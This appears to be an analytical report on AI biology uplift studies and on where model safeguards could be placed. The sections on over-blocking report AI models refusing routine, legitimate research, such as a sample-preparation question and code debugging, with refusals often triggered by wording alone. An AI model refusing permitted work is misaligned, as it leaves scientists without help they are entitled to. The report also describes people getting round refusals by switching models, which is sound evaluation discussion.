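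According to the framework, earlier standards give too little guidance on how to report people's interaction with AI, including the instructions participants received and how they changed or accepted the model's output. These details matter especially for process-level evidence because they connect what a model advised to what a person did. For models that outsiders can't inspect, the framework treats prompts, logs and metadata as necessary for repeating a study.

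The framework also sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This requires about 70% more participants for a two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect. None of the differences in task success between the arms of Active Site's study would meet the threshold, including the cell-culture result among regular attenders (p = 0.025).

A strict threshold makes sense for process-level studies, which tend to involve many comparisons, but it could lead readers to dismiss useful evidence from small studies. The framework's guidance to emphasize an effect's size and interval over a yes-or-no test partly avoids this. A reader can then see that a step might matter a great deal, even if the study was too small to establish that it does.

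## Using the findings to design targeted safeguards

The case for putting a safeguard at a particular step depends on four claims: the step limits how many people succeed, AI helps people past it, a measure at that step would reduce harmful use, and the burden on legitimate users is acceptable. Public studies have partly tested the first two and barely tested the third. Most of the evidence on the fourth comes from putting test questions to models, not from watching scientists work.

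| Claim | Evidence it needs | What public studies offer |
|---|---|---|
| The step limits success | How many more people finish when they get help at that step alone | Counts of where people stopped, and rough estimates from them |
| AI helps people past the step | A randomized comparison that records the step for everyone | A few comparisons on harmless tasks, mostly with wide intervals |
| A measure there reduces harmful use | A comparison of people with and without the safeguard, when they can also turn to other sources | Apparently no trial designed to test this |
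| The cost to legitimate users is acceptable | How often the safeguard blocks ordinary work, and how much work people lose | Refusal rates on test prompts, but not the work lost |

Active Site's trial could not test the third claim, because its models ran without safety classifiers and its participants did not have to obtain their own materials.

OpenAI's 2024 study can't isolate the effect of refusals either, because its biologists and students differed in expertise as well as in which version of GPT-4 they used. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study rarely described safeguards as an obstacle, and Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, concluded that refusals had hindered them little. That study used models from 2025, and some developers have since restricted help with biology much more broadly.

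A safeguard in a model can remove only the help that the model gives. In Active Site's cell-culture task, 69% of the LLM arm and 55% of the internet arm succeeded. If the models caused the whole difference, blocking all their help would have prevented about one in five of the LLM arm's successes, and more than half of the arm would still have succeeded. The same block could stop everyone at a step that nobody can pass without AI, but Romero-Severson and colleagues doubted that researchers could easily find a realistic task like that.

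### Proposals from Los Alamos and METR

Romero-Severson and colleagues made one of the few published proposals based directly on watching novices. They identified the interaction between people, AI and equipment as a likely point of failure and a "potential locus of control", a place where a restriction might limit misuse. For example, a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

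The pilot offers little support for having chatbots refuse to explain how to operate laboratory equipment. The chatbot confused volunteers by describing buttons that didn't exist, so a refusal would have spared them bad advice. Refusing makes more sense for later models that give correct instructions. But three of the five people without AI eventually finished too, with a specialist on hand. Ordinary students need to learn the same equipment, and they can often find manuals and videos for it. The researchers also warn that attackers would have access to different equipment, so a rule based on one laboratory's machines might not apply elsewhere.

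They also propose deriving repeatable benchmarks from human studies. A laboratory study can take months, so developers can't run one for every release, yet even a new user interface could change how much a model helps. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one or more large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out exactly where and how AI helps people. Researchers could then recreate those situations in text, video and audio and present them to each new model.

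This would be an easy way to keep checking the second claim. If a new model answers well where an old one misled people, the obstacle may be gone. But the benchmark could not show whether a novice would use the answer well, and it would cover only the obstacles people met with the older model.

Luca Righetti starts from the same timing problem in his February 2026 post for METR. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check the faster tests companies can run on each model. If a trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls. The plan would not work if the company can't reverse a release, for example because it has published the model for anyone to download, or if even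 a few months of higher risk would be intolerable.

Developers can tighten safeguards quickly only if the safeguards already exist. Righetti therefore separates when to start developing a safeguard from when it must work reliably. He thinks recent classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waited for a worrying trial result would have to rush the work or delay its release. Early use also gives developers time to stress-test a safeguard and make it wrongly block fewer scientific questions.

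The drawback is that legitimate users face restrictions before anyone has shown the restrictions are necessary. Righetti recommends thinking in advance about which trial results should trigger a safeguard's use, which would at least give users a standard for judging the restrictions.

### How developers choose what to restrict

Anthropic has moved from narrow restrictions to broad ones, and then partly back. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) described its protections as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks. It blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the more capable Fable 5 in 2026, then loosened the restrictions that August.

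Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic components of snake venom. Starting with a broad block let Anthropic release the model for other uses weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a more precise block.

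The block works through classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect restricted requests and outputs. When a classifier flags something, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic trains the classifiers from written rules, which it revised with advice from internal and external experts. The rules cover clearly harmful content, dual-use content (which could serve good or harmful purposes), and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. The August update narrowed the margin, but dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

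Anthropic draws these boundaries by subject and by how dangerous the content could be. It explains them using assessments of the model's abilities and does not cite evidence about which steps people fail at. That seems reasonable while such evidence is sparse, but it means the best-documented biology restrictions are not targeted in the way process-level studies could allow.

OpenAI also leans toward caution. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company says it puts safety first in dual-use cases and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

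Both companies try to reduce that friction by considering who is asking as well as what they ask. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organizations to request fewer restrictions by describing themselves and their intended uses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a program that gives vetted life scientists Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic worked with the US government to enroll the first participants. At launch, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

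Other safeguards act outside the model. Before shipping an order, a company that makes custom DNA can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism. These checks apply regardless of which chatbot the customer used, if any. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that biological harm requires physical work, so a person needs materials and equipment as well as advice.

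### What over-blocking costs

Many of the steps that stop novices are routine for scientists, so restricting AI help with those steps also blocks ordinary research. Some models refuse far more ordinary research requests than others.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in each set have the same framing but differ in risk, with one benign, one borderline and one dual-use. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 leading models tested in May 2026.

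A high refusal rate was a poor indicator of good judgement. The researchers scored how well each model discriminated by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on prompts it should refuse. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

The results page for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* highlights nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. A model can therefore refuse dangerous requests without blocking many benign ones, at least when the danger is obvious.

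Less obvious cases are harder. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the models that best refused dangerous prompts also wrongly refused more acceptable ones. Most of those mistakes were on questions close to dangerous areas of knowledge, not on plainly harmless biology. SecureBio calls the trade-off "real but bounded" and thinks defining the boundary better could reduce it. Process-level evidence might help define that boundary by showing which kinds of assistance change what people can do.

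AI agents doing longer tasks have the same problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software, reports significant refusal rates on routine research tasks. Refusals tended to depend on the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology, so a flagged keyword alone could block a harmless task.

Even a low false-refusal rate affects many people, because nearly all requests are legitimate. If, hypothetically, one biology request in 100,000 were harmful, a 3% rate would block about 3,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one received, and a 91% rate would block about 91,000. The harm from a refusal also depends on whether someone loses a minute or a project, which these benchmarks don't measure.

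Anthropic reports that its August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but it doesn't give the share of legitimate requests that still trigger one. An 85% cut could mean a fall from 60% to 9% or from 10% to 1.5%. Most of the benefit went to people with medical or educational questions. Professional researchers, who have the most to gain from a capable model, still can't use Fable for much of their work.

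Individual complaints show how a refusal can look to a scientist. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking several models about an established way of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the two best answers 85% and Opus 5's 75%. This was one question with one judge, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

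A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, describes blocks on debugging code and summarizing results. The user also found trusted access hard to get as an individual, or from outside the United States. Granting access by vetting organizations may therefore leave people without a large institution still facing these blocks.

Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* quotes James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, who finds chatbot refusals frustrating but thinks they are right. Measuring a refusal rate isn't enough to decide whether it is acceptable, because that is partly a judgement about how much ordinary research is worth giving up for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

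Screening outside the model can also block legitimate work, though one early result is encouraging. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a layer that checks genetic engineering research plans, and it refused none of 288 legitimate ones. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true refusal rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/288), or about 1.03%. That bound assumes the plans are independent, but the researchers generated them by varying a few details within fixed templates, and scientists phrase their plans in many more ways. The result also doesn't show that the system catches hazards, since a filter that approved every plan would also refuse none of them.

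### Switching to another model, and waiting for a better one

A person who meets a refusal can try another model. Uplift studies usually compare a model with the internet, not with the next-best model, so they can overstate how much a refusal would prevent. Suppose 20% of people pass a step with the internet alone, 35% with the best unrestricted model, and 40% with full help from a restricted model. A study comparing the restricted model with the internet would find an uplift of 20 percentage points. But if everyone the restricted model refused switched to the unrestricted one, the refusals would lower the pass rate by only 5 points.

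The gap between models can be small, as it was for the question that Opus 5.5 refused. Switching models can cost little, since the cheapest full answer cost about four cents. People can also go back to the internet, as some of RAND's planning teams did when their model refused detailed questions.

Safeguards can still help if the alternatives are worse. Anthropic's fallback deliberately sends blocked users to a weaker model, so they lose only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5. That limits both what scientists lose and how much protection the fallback gives against attackers. Some people may also give up after a refusal or choose a poor substitute, particularly novices, who often can't tell which model is best. No public trial has measured how many would. Switching models doesn't get around a check on materials, which is a good reason not to rely on the model alone.

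Some obstacles also disappear as models improve, without anyone evading a safeguard. Newer models avoid several of the cloning mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues traced in Active Site's trial. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with OpenAI's content filters switched off, the model scored higher on several biology benchmarks than any SecureBio had tested before. A developer that left a step unguarded because its model gave bad advice there could lose that protection with the next release.

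The finding can still serve as a warning. If people failed because a model misled them, a model that gives correct advice may help some of them succeed. Developers can prepare a safeguard for that step before the advice improves, as Righetti recommends. They can use a benchmark like the one proposed at Los Alamos to detect the improvement.

### Publishing where people fail

To put a safeguard in the right place, defenders need to know where and why people fail. The same information could help an attacker prepare, but how much it helps depends on how detailed it is. A developer can learn from a count of people who chose the wrong materials that the models gave poor support, but the count doesn't identify the right materials, which an attacker would need to know. Both would learn more from the chats and notebooks behind the count.

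Active Site consulted an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, who assessed the risks of publishing and authorized the paper. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. The team published its analysis plan and code, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* does not list participants' chats or notebooks among the public materials. Outsiders can therefore check the statistical analysis more easily than what the researchers recorded as a correct step.

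Rodriguez and colleagues could recode the cloning failures only because they had access to the notebooks. Their organizations, RAND and SecureBio, had both helped with the trial's design or operations. Restricted sharing let a second team find an important problem, but a critic with no connection to the trial could not have found it from the published paper.

Other studies never become public. Of the 16 discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, nine were published and four were under review. The interviewees did not expect the other three to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. If researchers are more likely to withhold studies that find dangerous uplift, the public evidence will understate how much AI helps attackers. Commercial secrecy could also distort the evidence, in a direction that is harder to predict.

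Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They suggested independent advisory boards, and reports with different levels of detail for different readers. One pointed to contracts that guarantee researchers the right to publish, but getting such terms depends on the researchers' bargaining power with the developer. Romero-Severson and colleagues favor sharing findings from future uplift studies, because the same knowledge can reduce risk and support beneficial research.

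Withheld evidence is a particular problem when a developer judges its own model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological risk, notes that Anthropic gave third parties a nearly final version of the model to examine for some other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological evidence. The reviewers called for outside verification because that evidence was largely subjective. Anthropic could show the details to a few vetted assessors, though everyone else would then have to rely on the assessors' summary.
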